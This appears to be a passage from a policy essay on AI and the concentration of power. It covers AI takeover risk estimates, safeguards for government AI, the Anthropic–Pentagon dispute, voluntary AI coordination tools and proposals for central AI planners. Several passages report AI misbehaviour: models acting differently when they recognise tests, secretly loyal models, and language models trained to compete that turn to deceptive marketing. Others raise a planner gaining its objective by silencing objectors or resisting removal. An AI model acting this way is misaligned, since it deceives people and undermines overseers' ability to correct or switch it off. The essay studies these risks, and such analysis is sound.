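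Christiano's numbers are far higher, but they are for a different event, an AI takeover. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. This estimate depends heavily on his view that, without a slowdown, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Someone who expected slower progress could accept the rest of his argument and reach a much lower estimate.

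Neither set of estimates covers a government that uses AI to run a totalitarian state in one country for 40 years, because that would not count as stable totalitarianism or as an AI takeover. Such a state seems much more likely than a regime that lasts forever, since several countries have already had totalitarian governments without AI.

### Rules for government use of AI

Most of the safeguards Forethought proposes, in its 2025 report and its later policy ideas, would replace something that human staff used to provide.

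| What human staff provided | Proposed replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unlawful orders | AI that follows the law, or at least won't help to overthrow the constitution | Someone has to decide what the law requires |
| Division of force among many commanders | A limit on how much autonomous force one person can direct, approval by several people, and several suppliers | A leader may demand exemptions in an emergency |
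| Witnesses who can testify or leak | Logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to oversight bodies, and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders can see little of classified work |

Forethought argues that AI should in principle be easier to audit than people, because models reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can check. That would be an improvement on a ministry where officials make agreements in unrecorded conversations. It is less reassuring if models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Christiano says they do.

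A Defense Department directive is currently the only American rule specifically for autonomous weapons, and an administration could withdraw it at any time. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But the leader would have no authority to remove some of them, such as oversight by a legislature, and a leader who never sees an easy opportunity might not try to seize power. One drawback of the proposals is that strict rules could slow a democracy's use of AI while its rivals press ahead.

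### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to a government can also try to limit how the government uses it. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, no American company had received that designation before.

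Anthropic sued in two courts, and has won in one and lost in the other. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not acted because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September, an appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on instances in which restrictions inside Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed. The majority rejected the company's free-speech claim because the majority thought the Pentagon was responding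 to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its opinions about regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

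People who worry about unchecked command see a model that can refuse as a partial substitute for an officer who can refuse. The appeals court treated that ability to refuse as a security risk. The Pentagon has a reasonable point, because an army can't easily plan around a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Forethought itself lists the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so giving them a veto over the armed forces could just move the problem from the government to the companies. Companies also can't easily enforce their terms, since government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models. Limits passed by a legislature would be more legitimate than contractual ones and harder for either side to drop.

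The dispute also complicates the claim that command matters more than the objective. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some requests, which limited what its users could order it to do, so a model's training can itself be a check on command.

### Rival powers and bad laws

One objection is that a would-be dictator would not be the only person with powerful AI. Other countries would have it, and so might opposition parties and newspapers. Forethought agrees that the risk is much greater if a single project has a large lead. But foreign rivals mainly prevent one regime from ruling the world, and do much less to protect the people living under that regime. North Korea's government has survived since 1948 despite having powerful enemies. Foreign rivalry can even make things worse at home, because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to automate its army quickly. Rivals inside the country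 are better protection, which is why Forethought wants legislators and judges to have capable AI of their own.

A different objection concerns the proposal that government AI should obey the law above any leader. Laws can be bad, and human discretion has often softened their effects. After the United States passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. An AI police force that enforced every statute would have caught far more of these helpers. Leaders can also change the law before they abuse it, as happens in an executive coup, and an AI that followed the new law would help them.

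Even in a sudden coup, it may not be obvious which side is acting legally. The Soviet plotters cited an article of the constitution that let the vice-president take over if the president could not do his job. An AI battalion that received its orders on the morning of 19 August would have had to work out whether Gorbachev was really ill.

These are good reasons not to rely on law-following AI alone, but they count more against AI that enforces the law than against AI that only obeys it. A government could require its AI systems to refuse illegal orders without letting them carry out every legal one. For example, it could leave arrests and evictions to human officials, who can still hesitate.

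## The view that AI coordination can stay voluntary and spread power

People who hold this view accept that AI could help a ruler do without soldiers and clerks. But it could also help soldiers, clerks and everyone else organise. Supporters of this view expect the second effect to matter more, because small groups already organise easily and large ones mostly can't.

Several groups have proposed tools for voluntary coordination. Forethought, which also studies AI-enabled coups, published design sketches for such tools in 2026. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang look for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised AI governance, drawing on Taiwan's experience while Tang was its first digital minister. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents bargain with each other over noise, pollution and building. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal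 capacity. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by his DeepMind colleagues Tomašev, Franklin and others, discusses how to design markets in which such agents trade.

### Why large groups lose to small ones

Suppose a factory would gain $1 million by raising its emissions, which would do $200 of harm to each of 10,000 nearby residents, or $2 million in total. To stop the increase, the residents have to find each other, work out what the permit means and agree on a demand. If that takes $300 worth of time each, organising isn't worth it even if they are sure to win. The factory only has to pay a lawyer $50,000.

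If AI cuts everyone's costs by 99%, the factory saves $49,500, which hardly changes its position. The residents can then organise for $3 each and protect $2 million.

Each resident would still prefer to let the other 9,999 do the work. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study how far an organisation can overcome this problem if it can neither pay nor punish its members. In their simplest design, the organisation asks who is willing to help. If too few volunteer, it calls the effort off and nobody wastes time. If enough volunteer, it randomly picks exactly as many as it needs. Each person it picks knows that the effort will fail without them, so they have a reason to turn up.

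This makes a large difference to groups of thousands, some of which would otherwise have no chance, and AI could run such a scheme at very little cost. In very large groups, success depends on how fast the number of people needed grows. If it grows more slowly than the group's size to the power of two-thirds (100-fold when the group grows 1,000-fold), success becomes almost certain, and if it grows faster, success becomes almost impossible. A petition that needs a fixed number of signatures meets the condition for success, but a strike that needs half the workforce doesn't. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that at the scale of a nation, voluntary coordination often won't be enough and a government has to be able to compel people. The case for voluntary tools is therefore strongest for groups such as tenants, patients or the residents of one town.

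Easier coordination could also stop some coups. If a tool had privately shown each of the nine battalion commanders in the earlier example how many of the others objected, it would have exposed the plotters' bluff.

### The proposed tools

Forethought's facilitation tool is for groups of 3 to 300 people. It briefly interviews each member in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and follows up with those whose answers could change the map. It then suggests a next step, which members approve or complain about, and revises it until most find it acceptable. The Habermas Machine already does part of this.

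For larger groups, Weyl and Tang favour tools such as Polis, an open-source program used in Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations. As Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* chapter explains, participants write short statements and vote on each other's instead of replying. The software groups people who vote alike, then displays the statements typical of each group and those that win support across groups. Suppose two camps have 500 members each. One statement gets 480 votes from the first camp and 140 from the second, and another gets 300 from each. The first statement has more votes in total, but Polis would highlight the second as common ground. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, similarly favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful.

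The same chapter points out that these opinion maps can help people who share a view find each other and organise, including people who oppose the consensus. That would work against totalitarian rule, but a regime that could attach names to the map could use it to identify dissidents.

Forethought's negotiation tool gives each party an AI delegate. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can hear confidential information without passing it on. The delegates then bring back a proposal, which their users can accept or reject. Forethought thinks today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations and suggests starting with matters like the office thermostat.

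**Arbitration** by AI would make small promises enforceable. A customer who is owed $200 won't spend thousands on a lawsuit, but might use an AI arbitrator that costs a few dollars. Both parties agree in their contract to use it. If they have a dispute, the arbitrator gathers documents and messages, hears both sides and explains its ruling, and a deposit can then change hands automatically. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one to involve a human, and can ultimately go to court. Moving the money before an appeal is tolerable for a $200 deposit, but an eviction would have to wait until the appeal was decided.

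**Matching** would help people find others with compatible aims. With a user's permission, software would use their emails, searches and chatbot history to build a profile of what they want. It would then look for matches and reveal just enough for both people to decide whether to talk.

**Oversight** tools would monitor institutions instead of citizens. A public body would deposit its internal records in a sealed system, where AI would compare them with the body's public claims and report contradictions without releasing the records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An institution with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer, so a law might have to compel institutions to take part.

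### Bargaining between personal agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal without a regulator. Bargaining is rarely easy, because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier thinks AI agents could do all this in moments. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent either pays it or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road.

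His agents could also form coalitions. If a factory applied to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately name a joint price. No planner would need the complete ranking of everyone's needs that Hayek thought impossible, because each agent would need only its own user's preferences.

Bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights. Those rights determine whether the residents must pay the factory to stop polluting or the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. Krier would let existing law and democratic politics assign the rights. He also acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply just because he needs the cash. Krier suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions.

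Tomašev and colleagues deal with unequal wealth by giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency. Suppose two people want the same holiday flat and each person's agent has 100 tokens. One agent might give way in return for 30 tokens, which it could spend later on something its user cares about more. Their standard of fairness, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should end up preferring another person's purchases and leftover tokens to their own.

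Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill, and early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. Equal budgets also require a way to stop people from claiming twice, such as "proof of personhood", which can involve scanning people's irises. Tomašev and colleagues also raise the possibility of outlawing transactions with unregistered agents and expelling agents that break the rules. This could reduce fraud, but if people found housing and work through agents, someone who lost a registration could lose access to both. A market meant to spread power would then meet the test's second condition, because it could deprive people of things they cannot do without.

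### Rules meant to keep the tools voluntary

The proposals share five main rules: people opt in, they can choose between providers, the system keeps records that others can check, a human hears appeals, and AI advises without deciding.

The simplest way to keep AI coordination voluntary is to include only people who opt in. Forethought's arbitrator binds only people who signed up for it. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI assistance in public debate to be optional and not the default. The water assistant's default enrolment would break that rule.

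Competition between providers is supposed to keep agents loyal to their users. Krier expects switching to be so easy that people quickly abandon bad agents. That seems optimistic, since he also wants an agent to spend years learning its user's values and habits. Anyone who switched would have to start again with an agent that knew nothing about them, unless they could take their profile with them. Agents from different companies also need to work together. Tomašev and colleagues call for open standards to prevent "walled gardens", and *The Coasean Singularity* likewise predicts that outcomes will depend on whether agents work within or across platforms.

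Access to a system's code and records lets outsiders check how it works and what it did. Polis publishes its code, so anyone can examine how it sorts opinions. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof log of every agent's actions. This would help investigators, but it would also create a detailed history of people's lives, which would be dangerous if the wrong people could read it.

The proposals differ on who can get a human to hear their case. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, AI monitors flag suspicious transactions, a second automated system can freeze accounts, and only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases reach human experts. Forethought would let either party bring in a human for a fee. Letting people decide when they need a human is safer than letting the system decide, but a fee would shut out some of those with the most to lose. A free appeal would be better in disputes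 over something essential.

The last rule, that AI should inform choices and not make them, comes from Enríquez and colleagues. They want systems to offer several options instead of one recommendation, and to find agreement in what people have written instead of writing it for them. Krier's agents would break this rule thousands of times a day, since nobody could approve every payment from a passing truck. It makes sense to apply the rule according to the stakes. An agent could spend a few cents without asking, but would need its user's approval to sell their right to object to a factory.

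A system could follow all five rules and still put pressure on people. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a discount to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food. Suppose 100 customers pay $100 a month, and the healthiest 80 accept a $20 discount. The other 20 have higher medical costs on average, so the insurer raises their premium from $100 to $150. They now pay $70 more than those who accepted. Their choice was voluntary when the insurer made the offer, but is much less so now. A legal limit on the difference between the two premiums would preserve the choice.

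### Collusion, coups and private data

Forethought concedes that its tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. Today, someone planning a coup risks being reported each time they approach an officer. A confidential matching service could find willing officers without that risk, so it would help the plotters as well as the nine commanders who opposed them.

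Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, and that careful developers can influence which versions come first. It leaves open which versions would do more good than harm. That somebody else is likely to build the tools is a weak reason to build them sooner. A better reply is that tools used in the open favour large groups, because a mass movement, unlike a coup plot, doesn't need secrecy. But dissidents under a dictatorship do need it, so a ban on confidential tools that protected a democracy could deprive them of tools they rely on.

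Matching also depends on intimate data, since it works best with information about what people want but haven't said publicly. Companies and governments can use this data for surveillance if it is widely visible, but hiding it from everyone may conceal collusion. Forethought has no settled answer to this tradeoff.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it had enough money without disclosing its budget, and a resident could prove that they lived in a town without giving their name. These proofs protect information that passes between agents, but they don't protect a person's profile from the company that stores it or from a government that orders the company to hand it over. Keeping profiles on people's own devices would make mass seizure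 harder.

### One model behind many agents

Krier imagines a great variety of agents, but accepts that many may be built on a few underlying models. Suppose 20 companies in a town offer AI delegates, and all of these delegates run on the same model, as do the local mediator and arbitrator. If that model misinterprets text written in a minority dialect, switching to another company's delegate won't help people who write in it, and an automated appeal is likely to repeat the mistake.

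Such failures are a realistic worry. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries under-represent minority opinions, and that the values models express are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also warn that models tend to flatter users by confirming what they already believe. A delegate that flattered its user could send them into a negotiation with unreasonable demands. A secretly loyal model would be worse, because it could represent both sides and judge the dispute between them.

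Errors can also spread through a market faster than people can react. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading probably caused. They propose automatic freezes, small trials, and separate local currencies to stop a failure in one market from spreading to others. Towns could also require the arbitrator to use a different model from the one the delegates use, or run an older model alongside it and have people investigate when the two disagree. These precautions cost money, and if one model is clearly the best, most companies will want to use it.

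### The limits of honest bargaining

Even perfectly secure and impartial AI could not find every good deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private. As Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, summarise the theorem, no method of arranging the trade can meet four conditions at once:

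1. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
2. Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.
3. Both sides do best by telling the truth.
4. The trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose Ana would pay up to $60 for Ben's bicycle, and Ben would accept $40. Each tells an AI mediator their figure in confidence, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the two, so honest answers give a price of $50. If Ana says $50 instead, she pays only $45. Ben is similarly tempted to overstate his figure. If he says $52 while she says $50, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have gained from one.

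To remove the temptation, the mediator has to stop each person's answer from affecting their own price. It could charge Ana the $40 that Ben asked for and pay Ben the $60 that Ana offered. Neither could then gain by lying, but the mediator would be short $20, the entire gain from the trade. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, calculates that if each person's figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, trade produces an average gain of about $17 per pair, while keeping both sides honest requires giving each of them about $17.

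A cleverer mediator doesn't help, because the theorem covers every possible method. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) notes that the theorem applies only when the two sides can't be sure there is anything to gain. The problem also fades in markets with many buyers and sellers. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes benefit from misleading its mediator, and hopes to make such occasions rare or hard to recognise.

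A mediator could get around the theorem and complete more deals by using a subsidy, forcing people to trade, or reading Ana's messages to find out what she would really pay. If its owners judged it by the number of deals it completed, compulsion and surveillance would therefore improve its results. To stay voluntary and private without a subsidy, it has to let some good deals fail.

The problem gets worse with more people when they all have to agree on one decision. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under mild conditions the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, similarly found that in large groups, bargaining that treats everyone alike either changes almost nothing or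 becomes coercive. People who would gain from a change understate their gains to avoid paying for it, and people who would lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. They have little reason to be honest in a large group, because one person's lie is very unlikely to prevent the deal.

Lehrer and Neeman give the example of American oil fields, where it is more efficient for the owners to run a field as a single unit. Although there was general agreement on this, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery.

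This is a serious difficulty for Krier's neighbourhood deals, in which a developer has to find a price that every homeowner will accept. Suppose a developer would pay a total of up to $500,000 to build near 100 homes. Ninety-nine owners would each accept $1,000, and one would need $50,000. The building should go ahead, because compensating everyone would cost only $149,000. But Krier's proposed bargaining club pays all its members the same price, to discourage exaggeration. It would have to pay everyone $50,000 to satisfy the last owner, or $5 million in total, and the deal would fail. Paying each owner what they asked for would be cheaper if they were all honest, but it would give them a reason to ask for more.

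Krier proposes charging people who repeatedly name very high prices, and making any coalition that blocks a project compensate those who lose by its refusal. That would probably get more homes built. But a homeowner who has to pay for refusing is left worse off, so the offer has become a threat by the baseline test. The town could instead approve projects by majority vote and compensate the neighbours. This would also override some people's objections, but under rules they could campaign to change.

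Either way, someone has to enforce the result, and Krier leaves that to the state. He acknowledges the problem, raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that no outside authority can hold the state itself to a bargain. He answers that public records would make a broken promise obvious and politically damaging. That would deter a government that has to win elections much more than one that doesn't.

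## The view that a central AI planner would do more good than harm

Voluntary bargaining tends to fail in large groups, and even successful deals need someone to enforce them. Some writers conclude, for different reasons, that a single system should direct society from the centre. Some socialists want computers to plan the economy because they think a plan would be fairer and less wasteful than a market. Some writers on catastrophic risk want an authority strong enough to stop competition or new weapons from destroying what people value, and many of them could accept a market economy under that authority.

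### A computed plan with public control

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell made the most detailed economic proposal in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), just after the Soviet collapse. They reject the excuse that the Soviet Union was never really socialist, and think socialists have to explain why it failed.

Soviet planners decided how to divide the country's output between consumer goods and heavy industry. Workers had no say in this, so they needed some other reason to carry out the plan. Under Stalin, they were motivated by terror and some pioneering enthusiasm. Under Brezhnev both faded, and the economy stagnated. Cockshott and Cottrell conclude that without democracy, the leaders of a planned economy "will be driven to coercion". Hayek also expected grudging obedience, but he blamed the plan itself, whereas Cockshott and Cottrell expect people to work willingly for a plan they have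 chosen.

In their system, the public would decide democratically how much labour to devote to areas like health, education and new investment. People would make most personal purchases with labour tokens, earning one for each hour worked, minus tax. Each product's label would show how many hours it took to make. According to P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, tokens would disappear once spent, so nobody could speculate with them.

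Suppose a coat takes ten hours to make, the planners have ordered 1,000, and more than 1,000 people want one at ten tokens. The shops raise the price to 12, where the coats just sell out, and the planners order more because the price in tokens is higher than the hours of work. If the coats sell out only at eight tokens, the planners order fewer. Nobody has to rank coats against shoes on everyone's behalf, so this method avoids part of Hayek's ranking problem. The problem remains for hospitals and railways, where people who lose the vote still have to live with the result.

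Cottrell blames the Soviet failure partly on a shortage of computing power. According to *Planned capitalism*, he told a German newspaper that Soviet planners could plan only a small subset of products in detail, and that they did well in the arms industry. Faster computers might remove the limit on detailed planning, but they would not keep the planners answerable to the public.

Cockshott and Cottrell draw on ancient Athens to argue against elections, which they think produce oligarchy, and for governing bodies whose members are chosen by lot (Equality by Lot, *Cockshott and Cottrell*, 2025). A party would find it hard to fill such a body with its supporters. They also want to separate control of natural resources from the benefits of using them. An independent trust would own all the land and license its use to the planners, but the revenue would go to other public services, so the trust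 would gain nothing by granting a license. They cite the Aral Sea as a warning. It was drying out because officials who wanted more cotton had diverted the rivers that fed it.

These are serious safeguards, but almost everyone would depend on public bodies for a living, because hiring for profit would be almost impossible. Workers could sue for punitive damages if a private employer paid them less than the full value of their labour. Hayek's worry about newspapers that depend on the state for paper would therefore still apply.

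Under a central planner, citizens might lose the ability to withhold a tax in protest. In *Reflections on Economic Democracy* (2004), Cockshott and Cottrell recall writing the book during the Scottish campaign against Margaret Thatcher's poll tax. At the campaign's height, about half of Glasgow's working-class population were withholding the tax, and pickets kept collectors away from people's homes. Cockshott and Cottrell credit the movement with bringing Thatcher down. In an economy where a state bank held everyone's tokens, the government could deduct a tax before anyone had a chance to withhold it.

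### Planning inside Walmart and with big data

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), point out that large companies already plan on an enormous scale. At Walmart, managers and software decide which stock goes to which store, using sales data that the company shares with its suppliers. The stores do not bid against each other. Phillips and Rozworski contrast this with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman split it into units that fought each other for resources. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. It was already in decline before the split, so its collapse is weak evidence against internal markets, but Walmart's success shows that planning can work in a very large organisation.

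They want the public and workers, not shareholders, to set the goals of such planning, and warn that nationalising a company does not achieve this by itself. Hayek argued that central planning leads to dictatorship, but they argue that dictatorship ruined Soviet planning, because frightened managers reported false figures.

Walmart is a poor model for a state in two respects. Its owners already agree on a goal, profit, so its planners never have to rank the needs of a whole society. Its customers and workers can also leave. If Walmart orders 10,000 ugly coats, shoppers buy coats elsewhere and the company soon learns of its mistake. Many workers it treats badly can find other jobs, although this is harder in a town with one big employer. People who disliked a national planner would have to emigrate. Walmart's record is therefore evidence about planning by an organisation that people can leave.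 Democratic control would give a state's subjects a say instead, but voting corrects mistakes slowly, and a permanent minority might never get what it wants.

In China, the revival of interest in planning came partly from business. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that big data would give planning a larger role over the next three decades. In 2017, the economists Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li proposed a "plan-oriented market economy" based on big data and online platforms. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that AI could correct the failings of the market's "invisible hand", but that a few data billionaires would take the gains unless the public owned the AI.

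In a one-party state, a publicly owned planner would belong to a government that voters cannot dismiss. Public ownership could stop a company from taking control of the planner, but it would not stop the party. Cockshott and Cottrell at least try to solve that problem by proposing bodies of randomly chosen citizens.

### Competition that destroys what people value

One argument for a central AI planner is that it could protect people from a danger that markets and elections might not contain. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines rats on an island, some of whom spend their time making art. As the island fills up, the rats that only look for food leave more offspring, until no artists remain, even though none of the rats wanted this. Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value.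 Those who make the sacrifice win, and the others have to copy them or disappear. He calls this process Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

Alexander accepts that several things hold the process back. Resources are sometimes plentiful, and cruelty has physical limits, since a starving slave cannot work. Companies need customers and workers, and politicians need voters. People also coordinate through laws and customs. But he expects technology to weaken these protections. For example, a coffee plantation that needs pickers has to offer conditions they will accept, but one with robots does not.

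In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander argues that one country could not opt out of competition, because rivals that kept competing would eventually overwhelm it. He therefore wants to install "a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligent AI that optimises for human values and prevents competition from destroying them. He does not trust a human ruler to do this, because with perfect coordination by one person "you risk Stalin". Unlike a human ruler, an AI might not need generals and officials, but people who fear unchecked command over AI see that independence as the main danger.

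One of Alexander's thought experiments suggests that totalitarianism may not need a ruler. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. The country would come close to meeting all four conditions for totalitarian control, even though it has no dictator or party.

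The blog Nintil replies that someone would complain at a family dinner, their relatives would not kill them, and the secret would spread between trusted groups until the system collapsed. This is plausible if people can talk privately, so it matters whether a coordinating system monitors their conversations.

Nintil also answers Alexander's example of 1,000 fish farms that pollute one lake, a coordination problem like that of the ten fishing boats. Unfiltered waste wipes out everyone's profit. Each farm would earn $700 a month if all used filters, but any single owner earns more without one. Nintil suggests a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign, with fines for anyone who then removes a filter. Because one refusal blocks the contract, each owner gains $700 a month by signing and nothing by refusing. One owner could still demand a payment from the other 999 before signing,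 a problem that defeats many voluntary deals in large groups. Nintil would leave such disputes to courts.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that most of Alexander's examples have turned out much better than the theory predicts. Poison does not keep getting into the coffee, most countries spend a tolerable share of their income on their armies, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. In his follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality people compete on, but argues that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of valuable things survive.

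This is a good answer to the claim that competition has already ruined the world, but a weaker answer to Alexander's forecast. Mowshowitz concedes that the usual defences would not work against a superintelligent optimiser, and Nintil does not solve that problem either.

Some recent evidence supports Alexander's mechanism on a small scale. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2026), El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The effect could be smaller outside a simulation, since real customers might punish a dishonest seller over time. The result is also a problem for supporters of a central planner. If training a model to raise one score makes it neglect honesty, a planner with a single score could do the same, and people would have no competitor to switch to.

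### One authority for a dangerous world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to control major matters such as taxation and territory, and to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, according to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005). It need not manage daily life, and people might hardly notice a machine that enforced only a few background rules. A singleton's main attraction is that it could end arms races and other contests that separate states cannot stop.

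Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more urgent reason for central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something comparably bad.

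Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them, a far higher share than ordinary policing stops, would still miss at least eight.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived. If it detected something suspicious, a human officer would watch the feed and could send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that the system might have to exist before a dangerous invention appeared, because governments could have only hours or days to respond once instructions were online.

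Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether such a system should be built. He admits that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority police every aspect of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even an unused system would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it. He also suggests that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

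Measured against the four conditions, the Panopticon would reach almost all of life, and nobody could lawfully escape it. People's ability to organise against the government would depend on what the Panopticon's operators treated as suspicious. Bostrom's argument supports stopping only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the same cameras would also record other activities, such as strike meetings.

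Critics also question how likely the danger is. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. Given the figures above, the first point is reassuring only if "few" means almost none. Harsh surveillance might also turn some people into the violent enemies it was meant to catch.

### When one mistake affects everyone

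Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton makes everyone's future depend on a single system. A badly run state may lose a war, lose its people to emigration, or reform after seeing its neighbours prosper. None of these pressures can correct a bad world government, although a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it.

Suppose ten countries each face a decision with a 10% risk of ruin. If they decide separately, on average one country is ruined, and its people can flee to the others or copy them. If one planner decides for all ten, there is a 10% chance that all ten are ruined. The average number of ruined countries is the same, but if the single planner's decision goes wrong, no country is left to help.

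The comparison changes if one country's mistake harms everyone, as when a laboratory releases an engineered virus. If ten countries decide independently and each has a 10% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, compared with 10% for a single planner that is equally careful. This favours central authority for a few dangers that cross borders, and separate decisions for most other things. Some of Bostrom's more modest proposals address dangers of this kind, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

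### What defenders have to show

To show that a central AI planner would be benign, its defenders need a sound objective, adequate knowledge and a way to remove it.

Cockshott and Cottrell would let the public choose the objective, whereas Alexander asks an AI to serve human values that people have never agreed on. One proposed solution is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. An economic planner has to know what people want and what factories can produce, while Bostrom's system has to recognise a few thousand plotters among billions of people. Both would work badly if people were too frightened to report mistakes.

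A reliable way to remove the planner would make errors of either kind less dangerous, because people could correct them. Under a democratic world republic, voters could replace the leaders without breaking up the republic. With an AI planner, some public body would need the power to change the planner's objective or switch it off. The planner would also need to have no power over that body's members, which is difficult if it assigns their jobs and homes.

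The public would also need to be able to manage without the AI planner. If nobody else could organise food deliveries, people would go hungry if they voted to switch it off. A government could keep enough staff and stocks for each region to run its own supplies, and test this by having the regions do so for a month every year.

Letting people remove the AI might work for an economic planner, but it conflicts with the purpose of Alexander's gardener, which is supposed to end contests between rival groups. If people can remove the gardener, rival groups will compete to control or replace it. If nobody can, its makers have to get its objective right the first time.

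## What such a system would optimise

An AI planner's objective matters even if people can switch the planner off, because until they do, it will favour whatever raises its score on that objective. The proposed objectives differ greatly in how much a planner could raise its score by silencing objectors or changing what they want.

### Five candidate objectives

| Objective | What the system measures | Who sets it | How it treats a dissenter |
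|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reported preferences | How much people say they gain or lose | Whoever designs the survey and puts the answers on one scale | The objection counts, but enough small gains to others outweigh it |
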